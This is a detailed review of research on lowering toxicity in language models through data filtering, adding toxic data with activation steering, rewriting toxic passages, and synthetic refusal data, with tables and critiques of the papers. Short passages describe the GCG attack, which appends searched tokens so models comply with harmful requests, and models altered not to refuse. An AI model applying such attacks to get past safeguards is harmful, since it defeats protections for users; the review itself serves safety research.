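Coalson and colleagues trained models from scratch on one billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and replaced the filtered examples with clean text. Their word filter used the Shutterstock list. Their classifier filter removed everything that Detoxify scored above 0.25. These are the results for Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters:

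| Measure | No filter | Word list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP, all prompts | 0.591 | 0.448 | 0.357 |
| TP, toxic prompts | 0.848 | 0.637 | 0.513 |
| TP, non-toxic prompts | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.201 |
| TP, all prompts, scored for implicit toxicity | 0.563 | 0.455 | 0.410 |
| Perplexity on harmless text | 18.74 | 18.48 | 18.58 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 50.9% | 49.8% | 49.1% |

The classifier filter cut TP by 40% and barely raised perplexity. In the three other models tested, which had 160 million to 1 billion parameters, it cut TP by 41% to 46%. These figures are a best case because Detoxify did both the filtering and the scoring. When a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity scored the output instead, the reduction was 27%, and the classifier filter's advantage over the word list halved.

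Even so, filtering did better here than direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Pythia-1B had a TP of 0.433 after DPO and 0.138 with reward-augmented decoding, which steers the model while it generates.

Coalson and colleagues also estimated how much each training example contributed to Pythia-160M's toxic output, removed the examples with the highest estimates and trained the model again. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of it reduced toxicity by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. An ordinary classifier filter worked better than this more sophisticated method.

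Longpre and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on filter strength. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4. The last two columns of the table show the change from the unfiltered model.

| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
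| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | | |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Light filtering does little to reduce toxic output. Halving toxicity on non-toxic prompts requires a filter that discards almost 40% of the corpus, and discarding the same share of the Pile lowered it by only 29%. Filtering C4 with the word list removed 21% of the corpus and reduced the rate of toxic output on non-toxic prompts to 31.8%, nearly as low as with the classifier at a threshold of 0.5. The word list helped less on toxic prompts, where the rate was 74.7%.

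Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model to detect toxicity before measuring how well it recognised toxic text, but this extra training did not make up for the missing text. Most of the 5.2% loss came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to fool classifiers. On its hardest round the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The model could still recognise typical cases but had become worse at difficult ones, which matter most in moderation.

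The losses in question answering are harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues did not replace the text they removed, so their filtered models trained on less text. When Prabhumoye and colleagues filtered their data, they added other text to make up the difference, and accuracy on their five general benchmarks did not fall. But the model in the last row of the table also trained on less text and answered questions better, so the amount of text cannot fully explain the losses. Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of one or two per cent could be noise.

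They concluded that developers should preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pre-training and deal with toxic output later.

### The case for training on toxic text

Li and colleagues go further and argue that adding toxic text can make the finished model less toxic. Their argument starts from how a model stores concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. It has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a concept $i$ as its greatest overlap with any other:

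$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 when a direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 when it points the same way as another or exactly the opposite way. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also shifts them by 0.8 along the harmless concept's direction, so suppressing toxicity damages something unrelated.

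With $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions, the highest entanglement cannot fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

Li and colleagues tested how training data affects entanglement in a toy transformer with only four dimensions. The data came from three random processes with four sequences each, which gave 12 features and a lower bound of 0.43 on entanglement. They then varied how much of the data came from one process. When that process supplied little data, its features were much more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text should have a poorly separated concept of toxicity.

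They looked for the same effect in Olmo-1B, the 1-billion-parameter model they trained on C4 with 0% to 25% of 4chan posts. They trained a *probe* for each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Each probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts from the head's activations whether a text is toxic. When the model was trained with 25% 4chan data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average than when it was trained with none. This gain is small, but the number of highly accurate heads also rose, and the next step uses only the most accurate ones.

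That step is *inference-time intervention*, a form of steering. The researchers select the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model generates each token, they shift those heads' activations in the direction the probes associate with less toxic text. The parameters stay the same, and a larger shift gives stronger steering. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the loss is the average next-token loss on ordinary web text.

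| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic and had lower loss than the clean model with medium steering. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and shrank beyond that. General ability hardly changed. When Li and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens, MMLU accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan and between 31.4% and 32.8% with it.

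### How far this result reaches

The comparison is fairest between models with similar losses, such as the clean model under strong steering (2.88) and the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85). The 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its large advantage on both benchmarks therefore holds only for weak steering. The lowest toxicity scores in the table came at a loss of 3.23, which corresponds to a perplexity of 25 instead of 14. Li and colleagues also trained their probes on ToxiGen, which may be why steering worked so well on that benchmark.

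The result also holds for DPO, a form of preference training. After DPO, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the one with 10% 4chan data, with almost the same loss. This is arguably the strongest evidence in the paper, since developers use preference training far more widely than steering. After ordinary instruction fine-tuning, the model with 4chan data was only slightly less toxic than the clean one, at 25.8 against 28.0.

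Better steering may achieve some of the same gain without toxic data. *GAPS* (2026) compares steering at every step with conditional steering, which acts only when the text so far is toxic. Two conditional methods reached the same toxicity at lower perplexity in both models tested. Li and colleagues steered at every step, so part of the damage to their clean model may have come from steering when the text was not toxic.

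It is also unclear what the 4chan posts contributed, because they are conversational as well as toxic and no model in the experiment was trained on the same amount of polite forum text. The baseline was C4, which is already fairly clean, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a concentrated source of abuse and does not show that filtering an ordinary web corpus does harm.

It is also unclear how these findings apply to larger training corpora. The model with 10% 4chan data was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of it. If 4% of the samples in a one-trillion-token corpus are toxic, the share Prabhumoye and colleagues found in theirs, about 40 billion tokens already come from toxic samples. Large corpora probably contain enough toxic text without any additions if the number of examples matters, but they may not if the share matters, as the toy experiment suggests. Li and colleagues say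 that developers need to find the best proportion by experiment.

### Why developers filter lightly or heavily

Before 2023, developers of large models usually described their filters without giving reasons for them. Longpre and colleagues list as examples Google's T5, which used a word list; DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which used Google's SafeSearch; and LaMDA, which used safety classifiers.

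Meta was more explicit about its choice in *Llama 2* (2023), which describes models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It avoided aggressive filtering for three reasons: the base models would be more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, Meta would be less likely to remove some demographic groups from the data by accident, and less filtered models had needed fewer examples in later safety training. On ToxiGen, 21% to 26% of the base models' outputs were toxic, no better than most competitors. Meta suggested that light filtering might be the reason and advised against deploying the base models without further safety measures. *Dolma* (2024), the documentation of an open corpus of three trillion tokens, concludes that Meta apparently did no toxicity filtering at all.

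*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) explains that developers restricted to public-domain text, unlike those using web data, would not have enough left if they discarded everything toxic. Its pipeline keeps most of the data and uses synthetic text to deal with the toxic parts. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) favour more selective removal. They trained a classifier, HarmFormer, to distinguish pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it, so that a filter can keep the second kind.

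The evidence supports different choices depending on how a model will be released. If people will use the base model as it is, filtering with replacement is worthwhile, because no later step will reduce toxicity. It is also worthwhile if the weights will be downloadable and the developer relies on steering, because anyone can leave the steering out. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, leaving it out exposed a model with a toxicity of 46 instead of 31. A developer who controls all later training and deployment has more reason to filter lightly, especially if the model will moderate content.

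### Why a filtered model may still comply with harmful requests

A model trained on filtered text is less likely to use toxic wording because it has seen less of it. Coalson and colleagues' classifier filter cut Pythia-1B's TP from 0.47 to 0.25 on AttaQ, a set of questions written to provoke unsafe answers. But TP measures the language of the answers, not whether the model complied.

A model can decline a harmful request only if it recognises the request as harmful and has learned that refusal is an appropriate response. Filtering can weaken both abilities because it removes abuse and dangerous advice along with the objections and warnings that accompany them. If developers then train the filtered model to follow instructions, it learns to be helpful after seeing fewer examples of when to refuse.

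The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that clean data alone gives little protection against attacks. They attacked their models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the model trained on 10% 4chan data, although the clean model's ordinary output was a third less toxic. Under strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that may be due to chance.

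How developers filter also affects how well a model later learns to refuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed specialist knowledge, such as medicine, from the training data and then taught the models to refuse questions about it. Models trained with only the relevant tokens removed applied the refusals to new questions at least as well as an unfiltered model, while a model trained with whole documents removed did so poorly.

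According to the paper, toxicity is a harder case than medical questions, which a model can learn to refuse just by noticing unfamiliar terms. The words in a toxic sentence also occur in harmless ones, so the model has to judge how a speaker is using them, and a filter removes the examples it could learn this from. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* and work by Maini and colleagues examine the problem more directly, using models pre-trained only on safe text.

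## Rewriting toxic passages while keeping their meaning

Rewording a toxic passage can preserve useful content that a filter would discard. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, describe a forum user who insults two others and tells them to study electric motor theory. Their rewriter replaced the insult with "I disagree with your assessment" and kept the advice. They aim to find, for each text $x$, a rewrite $y$ that passes a test, such as a toxicity threshold, and differs from $x$ as little as possible. The main difficulty is measuring how much the meaning changes.

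Evidence from social media suggests that removing toxic text discards other content along with the rude words. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, simulated removing and rephrasing toxic tweets in a set of five million political tweets from the US. They represented each tweet as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Removing the 3% of tweets that Perspective API scored above 0.8 shifted the distribution of embeddings about as much as deleting four of 67 topics at random. Rephrasing toxic tweets with GPT-4o-mini shifted it less. The advantage was smallest for topics where abuse was common, since a tweet that contains only an insult has no other content to preserve.

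### Contrastive decoding

A small model may copy insults even when the prompt asks for a polite version, so some rewriters also adjust the token probabilities. Many of them use contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced to make generated text less repetitive. It runs a large "expert" model beside a small "amateur" one and scores each possible next token $x$ as

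$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x)$$

A token is eligible only if the expert gives it at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's top token. Without this limit, absurd tokens can score highest. In one example, the expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but it still had the highest score because the amateur gave it a probability nearly 40,000 times lower.

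For detoxification, a model trained on toxic text takes the amateur's place. Suppose the next word could be "idiots" or "people":

| Token | Ordinary model | Toxic model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.47 |
| people | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The ordinary model gives "idiots" the higher probability, but contrastive decoding chooses "people". *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) applied a similar comparison of expert and anti-expert models to rewriting. It was tested against older rewriters, including CondBERT, which masked words that a classifier associated with toxicity and used a second model to fill the gaps.

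### How the HSPD pipeline works

Shao and colleagues found that ordinary contrastive decoding often suppressed harmless words too and made rewrites incoherent. Their five-step pipeline, Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD), uses a gentler version called soft contrastive decoding.

1. **Prompt the rewriter.** A model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, receives the toxic text and an instruction to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content". The prompt includes one example, in which "terrible" becomes "bad". It does not explicitly ask the model to preserve facts.

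2. **Train a toxic model.** Shao and colleagues train a smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on the same collection of hate speech that they want to rewrite.

3. **Compare the two models at each token.** A distance $\delta$ measures how far apart their predictions are, and the pipeline converts it into a disparity factor between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

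If the models agree exactly, $\alpha$ is 0. If $\delta$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is $0.405/1.405$, or about 0.29. A larger disparity is a sign that toxic wording is likely at this point.

4. **Suppress the tokens that the toxic model favours most.** The pipeline ranks tokens by how much more probable the toxic model makes them and selects the top $k = \alpha V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. It keeps $k$ between 10 and half the vocabulary. Each selected token's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability, then changes as follows:

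$$s'_{\text{base}} = s_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,|s_{\text{toxic}}|$$

Suppose "idiots" has a logit of 6.0 in the rewriter and 8.0 in the toxic model, and $\alpha$ is 0.29. The new logit for "idiots" is $6.0 - 0.29 \times 8.0$, or about 3.7. If "people" has a logit of 5.5 and is not among the selected tokens, its logit doesn't change, and it becomes more likely than "idiots".

5. **Rank several candidates.** The rewriter produces three versions at each of six temperatures, settings that control how random the choice of tokens is. Each of the 18 candidates $y$ receives the score

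$$\lambda\,(1-t(y)) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sim}(x,y)$$

Here $t$ is the toxicity score from Detoxify, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A candidate with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.875, so it beats one with a toxicity of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.90, which scores 0.85.

The fourth step is not very selective, since an $\alpha$ of 0.29 gives a $k$ of about 43,000 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The penalty is also partly arbitrary, because adding the same constant to all the toxic model's logits would change how strongly the formula suppresses each token, even though the model's probabilities would stay the same.

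### Results after fine-tuning

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned existing base models on 640 rewritten texts and tested them with prompts from ToxiGen. The rewritten texts covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, which are the "seen" categories in the table, while disability was the unseen category. They used Detoxify to score 25 continuations per prompt and measured perplexity on the model's own output.

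| Model | TP, seen | TP, unseen | Perplexity | Dist-3 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.40 → 0.19 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 0.46 → 0.22 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.18 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 0.84 → 0.19 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 0.45 → 0.26 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 0.56 → 0.15 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

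HSPD lowered GPT-2 XL's score from 0.54 to 0.18. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of UniDetox, a competing method that fine-tunes on generated text. HSPD also lowered TP on seen categories from 0.55 to 0.20 on a newer model, LLaMA3.1-8B, though MMLU accuracy fell from 47.2% to 44.2%.

The large reductions in toxicity came with large losses in writing quality. Dist-3, a measure of variety, fell by about half in most of the models, and the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B's output more than doubled. The rewritten texts were slightly more varied than the originals (Dist-3 of 0.74 against 0.72), so the loss of variety probably comes from fine-tuning on so few texts. GPT-2 XL also stopped early more often, which left less room for toxic content. The share of its continuations with ten tokens or fewer rose from 4.6% to 9.1% on seen categories.

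### Which component does the work

The ablation on GPT-2 XL adds the components one at a time. All rows except the last use a single temperature.

| Texts used for fine-tuning | Candidates per text | TP, seen | TP, unseen | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.54 | 0.40 | – |
| Prompt only | 1 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.845 |
| Prompt and ranking | 3 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.866 |
| Prompt and suppression | 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.847 |
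| Prompt, suppression and ranking | 3 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.869 |
| Full pipeline | 18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | – |

Suppressing tokens produced most of the improvement. Ranking three candidates made the rewrites slightly more faithful but did not reduce toxicity. Increasing the number of candidates from three to 18 lowered TP on seen categories by another 0.10, perhaps because Detoxify selected from more versions. The wider range of temperatures may also have helped.

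Suppression mattered much less on the larger models. Rewrites made with the prompt but without suppression brought TP on seen categories down to 0.25 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.19 for OPT-6.7B and 0.18 for Falcon-7B. The 18-candidate ranking may explain part of this reduction, but it is unclear from the paper whether these rewrites went through it. Ordinary contrastive decoding slightly outperformed HSPD on LLaMA2-7B, with a TP of 0.15 on seen categories and 0.16 on unseen ones, and its output had lower perplexity.

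The rewriter's size also matters. Shao and colleagues report that suppression had almost no effect when the rewriter had 7 billion parameters, so a developer with access to a strong model should try a careful prompt first.

### Does this amount to cleaning the corpus?

Shao and colleagues' experiment with HSPD shows that a small set of rewritten hate speech can correct an existing model. All the models had already finished pre-training on ordinary web text, and the 640 rewrites amount to perhaps 23,000 words. The experiment therefore does not test their larger claim that HSPD removes toxicity at its source, so that a model never learns it. To test that, researchers would have to pre-train identical models on raw, filtered and rewritten versions of one corpus.

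The experiment also lacks a useful control: a model fine-tuned on 640 polite texts of similar length that weren't rewritten from hate speech. Without it, we can't tell whether the models benefited from the rewriting or just from extra training on civil language.

Detoxify both ranked the rewrites and scored the models, so the reported reductions in toxicity are probably larger than the real ones. The paper's examples also show its weakness at detecting politely worded prejudice. One prompt claims that any woman who sleeps with a trans woman is gay and should admit it. After fine-tuning, LLaMA2-7B continued it with "that's how I see it", which endorses the claim without using an insult.

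### Training rewriters on pairs of sentences

Developers can train a specialised rewriter instead of steering a general model. Using pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, the rewriter learns to predict the neutral sentence from the toxic one. *Text Detoxification* (2025) argues that this training is necessary because general-purpose models often restructure the whole input and lose part of its meaning. Its method adds reinforcement learning on toxic texts that have no neutral version, rewarding rewrites that are similar to the original and low in toxicity.

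Good pairs of toxic and detoxified text usually require more than deleting swear words. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes 701 pairs in Tatar, a Turkic language. Deletion alone was enough for 60 of them, while 607 needed rewording and 34 needed both.

Human-written pairs are expensive, so an alternative is to have a model write toxic versions of neutral sentences. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) tested this with models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, which they had modified not to refuse. They trained the same rewriter, BART-large, on each set of pairs and evaluated its output with a joint score for non-toxicity, similarity and fluency.

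| Toxic sentences | Joint score | Distinct insults in training data | Distinct insults left after rewriting the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.481 | 390 | 34 |
| Generated from ParaDetox, neutral sentences from human-made pairs | 0.428–0.459 | 293–367 | 36–45 |
| Generated from SST-2, negative film reviews | 0.322–0.362 | 326–386 | 40–49 |

Every synthetic set gave worse results than the human one. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the insults. One model used a single expletive 15,413 times, while the most common rude word in the human data appeared 6,080 times. Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) add in *ToxiGAN* that safety-trained models tend to write sanitised or generic text when asked for toxic examples.

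But the source sentences seem to matter more than the number of distinct insults, which explains the results poorly. One set based on film reviews contained 386 distinct insults, almost as many as the human data, and scored only 0.338. Another, based on ParaDetox, contained 310 and scored 0.459. Adding abuse to a negative review often changes its meaning, and the rewriters trained on those pairs had much lower similarity scores.

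A more promising approach is for developers to collect toxic sentences written by people and use models to write the neutral versions. Pletenev and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewriters trained on such pairs performed about as well as ones trained on pairs written entirely by people.

### Rewriting whole corpora

*Toxicity of the Commons* gives the most detailed plan for an open corpus, in this case Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of mostly 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. A small classifier called Celadon rates each text from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. Texts with a low total stay as they are. Those with a total of 4 to 6, or a single rating of 3 and zeros elsewhere, get a content warning. Llama 3.1 rewrites those with a total of 7 or more.

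Celadon makes this practical, since it rates 100,000 texts in five minutes, while Llama 3.1 needs 3.4 hours. But it also misses a lot of toxic text. It gave a rating of 0 to 21% of the test texts that Llama had given the highest rating for racial discrimination.

The paper does not train a language model on the rewritten text, so the rewriting plan's effect on toxicity is unknown. *Common Corpus* (2025), which documents the collection, describes Celadon as a filter used to remove harmful content before release.

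Jiang and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board using Gemini 1.5 Pro without contrastive decoding. In a single prompt, they instructed the model to list any true facts, write a quiz question about each, and then rewrite the messages neutrally without adding opinions. The average Perspective API score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that the same model generated from scratch. The rewrites were about as varied as the originals, while the conversations generated from scratch shared about three times as many two-word sequences with each other.

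A model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the rewrites, answered 92% of a sample of the quiz questions correctly. This score probably overstates how much information survived. The model that wrote the neutral versions also chose the facts for the quiz, in the same response, so any fact it overlooked was missing from the quiz too. Some questions are also easy to guess, such as whether California's weather is generally considered good.

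Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset takes at most about a third as much computation as training on it once. If a developer rewrites only the toxic 4% of a corpus, the rewriting takes about 1.3% as much computation as training on the whole corpus. Generating 18 candidates per text, as HSPD does, would raise that to about 24%. Developers can reuse the rewritten text for later models.

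### Auditing the rewrites

Automatic similarity scores do not catch every serious error. The tweets that Habibi and colleagues rephrased had an average similarity of 0.97 to the originals, yet some lost their central claim. The published examples contain several kinds of failure:

| Original | Rewrite | Problem | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rude complaint that foreigners annoy the writer | "Foreigners just don't bother me" | Reversed meaning | Shao and colleagues |
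| A slur for Jews, followed by "are in charge" | "the Jews have taken control" | The conspiracy theory remains | Shao and colleagues |
| A wish to stab a Muslim family | "I just want to intervene harshly" | Hidden threat, missing religion | Shao and colleagues |
| Accusations of serious crimes against Muhammad | "described in various ways, including controversial ones" | Lost claim | Habibi and colleagues |
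| A report that a politician's rivals "stole votes" | "mishandled votes" | Softened accusation | *Toxicity of the Commons* |
| "Whites" and "blacks" in an account of Southern labour | "Wealthy landowners" and "laborers" | Falsified history | *Toxicity of the Commons* |

The last two are especially worrying because the paper prints them, alongside its rewriting prompt, as examples of the method. The account of Southern labour is about race and criticises white people who refuse to work, but the rewrite removes race. It also adds a clause, absent from the badly scanned source, about people refusing manual labour even when "poverty stares them in the face".

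Some passages can't be rewritten to be harmless while keeping their meaning, because they contain only a hateful claim. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) avoids this problem by rewriting only mildly toxic sentences, excluding hate and personal attacks. HSPD's experiments, by contrast, used hate speech, which is the material least suited to rewriting.

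A developer can check for these problems before training:

1. **Decide what to rewrite.** Send a passage to the rewriter only if something worth keeping would remain without the abuse. Remove the others or handle them separately.
2. **Draw a varied sample.** Include every major source, language and level of toxicity, along with harmless texts that the classifier flagged by mistake. If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen rewrites, the true rate is probably below 1%.
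3. **Compare the claims.** Have reviewers list who did what to whom in both versions. They should check negations, names, numbers, dates and the strength of accusations.
4. **Track the groups mentioned.** Count references to race, religion, gender and disability before and after rewriting, and investigate any group that becomes much rarer.
5. **Protect quotations.** Compare quoted words exactly. Keep the original quotation, paraphrase it without quotation marks or mark the omission, so that the rewrite never attributes invented words to a real person.
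6. **Look for additions.** Highlight everything in the rewrite that has no basis in the original, including apologies, moral comments and guesses at illegible text. *Toxicity of the Commons* reports that its rewriter turned some purely toxic passages into arguments against the original view.
7. **Judge the prejudice separately from the wording.** Ask reviewers whether the rewrite still demeans a group, even if a toxicity classifier gives it a low score.
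8. **Keep the originals.** Store each one with its rewrite, the prompt and the model version, so that the developer can undo a bad batch.

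## Pre-training on synthetic text and synthetic tasks

Rewording a passage preserves its meaning, so it doesn't help when the meaning is harmful. A developer can instead have a model turn such a passage into new text that teaches something about it, such as a history lesson or a refusal. More radically, a developer can replace most of the web text with machine-written textbooks, or begin training on artificial exercises that contain no human language.

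### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

Maini and colleagues took the first approach with SafeLM, their model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harmfulness and treated them according to the score:

| Score | Examples from the scoring instructions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children | Keep |
| 1 | Mild profanity, a reference to alcohol | Rewrite with added context |
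| 2 | Minor personal insults, a brief mention of political or religious beliefs | Rewrite with added context |
| 3 | Stereotypes or insults about a social group, without aggressive intent | Rewrite with added context |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, detailed advice that could cause harm | Turn into a refusal, then an article |
| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, someone's private details | Turn into a refusal, then an article |

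A page receives the highest score that anything in it earns. GPT-4o-mini first scored a sample of pages and gave a short reason for each score. For the full corpus, Maini and colleagues used two cheaper scorers. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model that received the same instructions. The other was a small classifier that they trained on scored web pages along with 4chan posts, ToxiGen statements and Jigsaw's toxic comments. The final score of a page $x$ is the higher of the two:

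$$s(x) = \max\big(s_{\text{LLM}}(x),\, s_{\text{classifier}}(x)\big)$$

With this rule, a harmful page gets through only if both scorers miss it, but a harmless page is flagged if either scorer makes a mistake. If each scorer missed 20% of harmful pages and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 4% of harmful pages but flag 19% of harmless ones. Maini and colleagues report that the combination does flag too many harmless pages, which they accept because they mainly want to keep harmful text out of the safest group.

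Two of the models considered as scorers made striking errors. LLaMA 3.1-8B gave a score of 4 to a student's article about robotic sunglasses, citing "potential radiation exposure", and Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing "illegal activity". Neither model produced the final scores, but such mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary filter, because this pipeline would turn the page into a lesson about a danger that doesn't exist instead of just discarding it.

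### From a web page to a lesson

Maini and colleagues illustrate the rewriting step with a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, the photograph shows three Black victims, two of them hanging and one on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is a copyright notice and leftover website text, including an invitation to join the conversation.

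LLaMA 3.1-8B rewrote each page according to one of 12 instructions, chosen at random. The instructions specified different formats, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a chat between friends, usually for middle-school children. They also required the model to keep the original ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. The Duluth page became a conversation in which a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees. The parent replies that these killings were called lynchings, connects them to racism and says that everyone deserves kindness.

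The lesson provides moral context that the caption lacked. But the published part of the conversation leaves out Duluth, the year, the number of victims and the fact that people bought these postcards as souvenirs, which is arguably the most informative detail on the page. It also adds trees that the caption does not mention. Earlier instructions lost even more. When Maini and colleagues asked for a summary with a disclaimer, the model often skipped critical details. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked best. The resulting collection, SafeWeb, holds 100 billion tokens.

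A model instead turns pages that score 4 or 5 into dialogues between a user and an assistant. For example, a forum post that urges readers to send threats to an immigrant family might become a dialogue in which a user asks for help wording the threats. The assistant declines without condemning the user, explains the harm and suggests an alternative, such as mediation between neighbours. These dialogues form a dataset called RefuseWeb. Maini and colleagues replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations to make the dialogues more diverse and realistic.

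LLaMA 3.1-8B then converts the dialogue into a third-person educational article, perhaps about why threatening people is wrong. Almost nothing of the original post remains except its subject, so this method is closer to replacing the text than to rewriting it.

### What each kind of text contributed

The main ablation added these kinds of text one at a time. Maini and colleagues then gave every model, including the one trained on raw data, the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Next, they fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a benign collection of school mathematics problems, before measuring the ASR in the table.

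| Pre-training text | ASR after benign fine-tuning | Average of nine benchmarks | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Pages scoring 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – | – |
| + moral-education articles | 23.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

The paper's text gives 20.0% for the last step, but two of its charts show 23.0%, which is probably right. The text also says that moral education brought the largest gain, which is wrong whichever figure is correct. Moral education lowered the ASR by 2.1 points, or by 5.1 if the text's figure is correct, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5 points and the rewritten pages by 10.2.

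Surprisingly, training only on the safest pages made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. This fits the concern that filtering removes warnings and objections along with the abuse. However, a score of 0 rules out even mild swearing and passing mentions of religion, so this filter is much stricter than one aimed at toxicity. The result doesn't show that removing only the hateful pages would have the same effect.

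Some of the differences may also be due to chance. If we treat the models' results as independent samples, we need about 750 test prompts per model to distinguish a five-point gap near 40% from sampling error, and about 3,000 for the 2.1 points credited to moral education. Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty.

SafeWeb has an educational tone throughout and none of the clutter found on pages like the Duluth one, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from explaining harmful material and how much from adding clean, educational text. Training another model on the same amount of synthetic lessons made from harmless pages would help separate the two effects.

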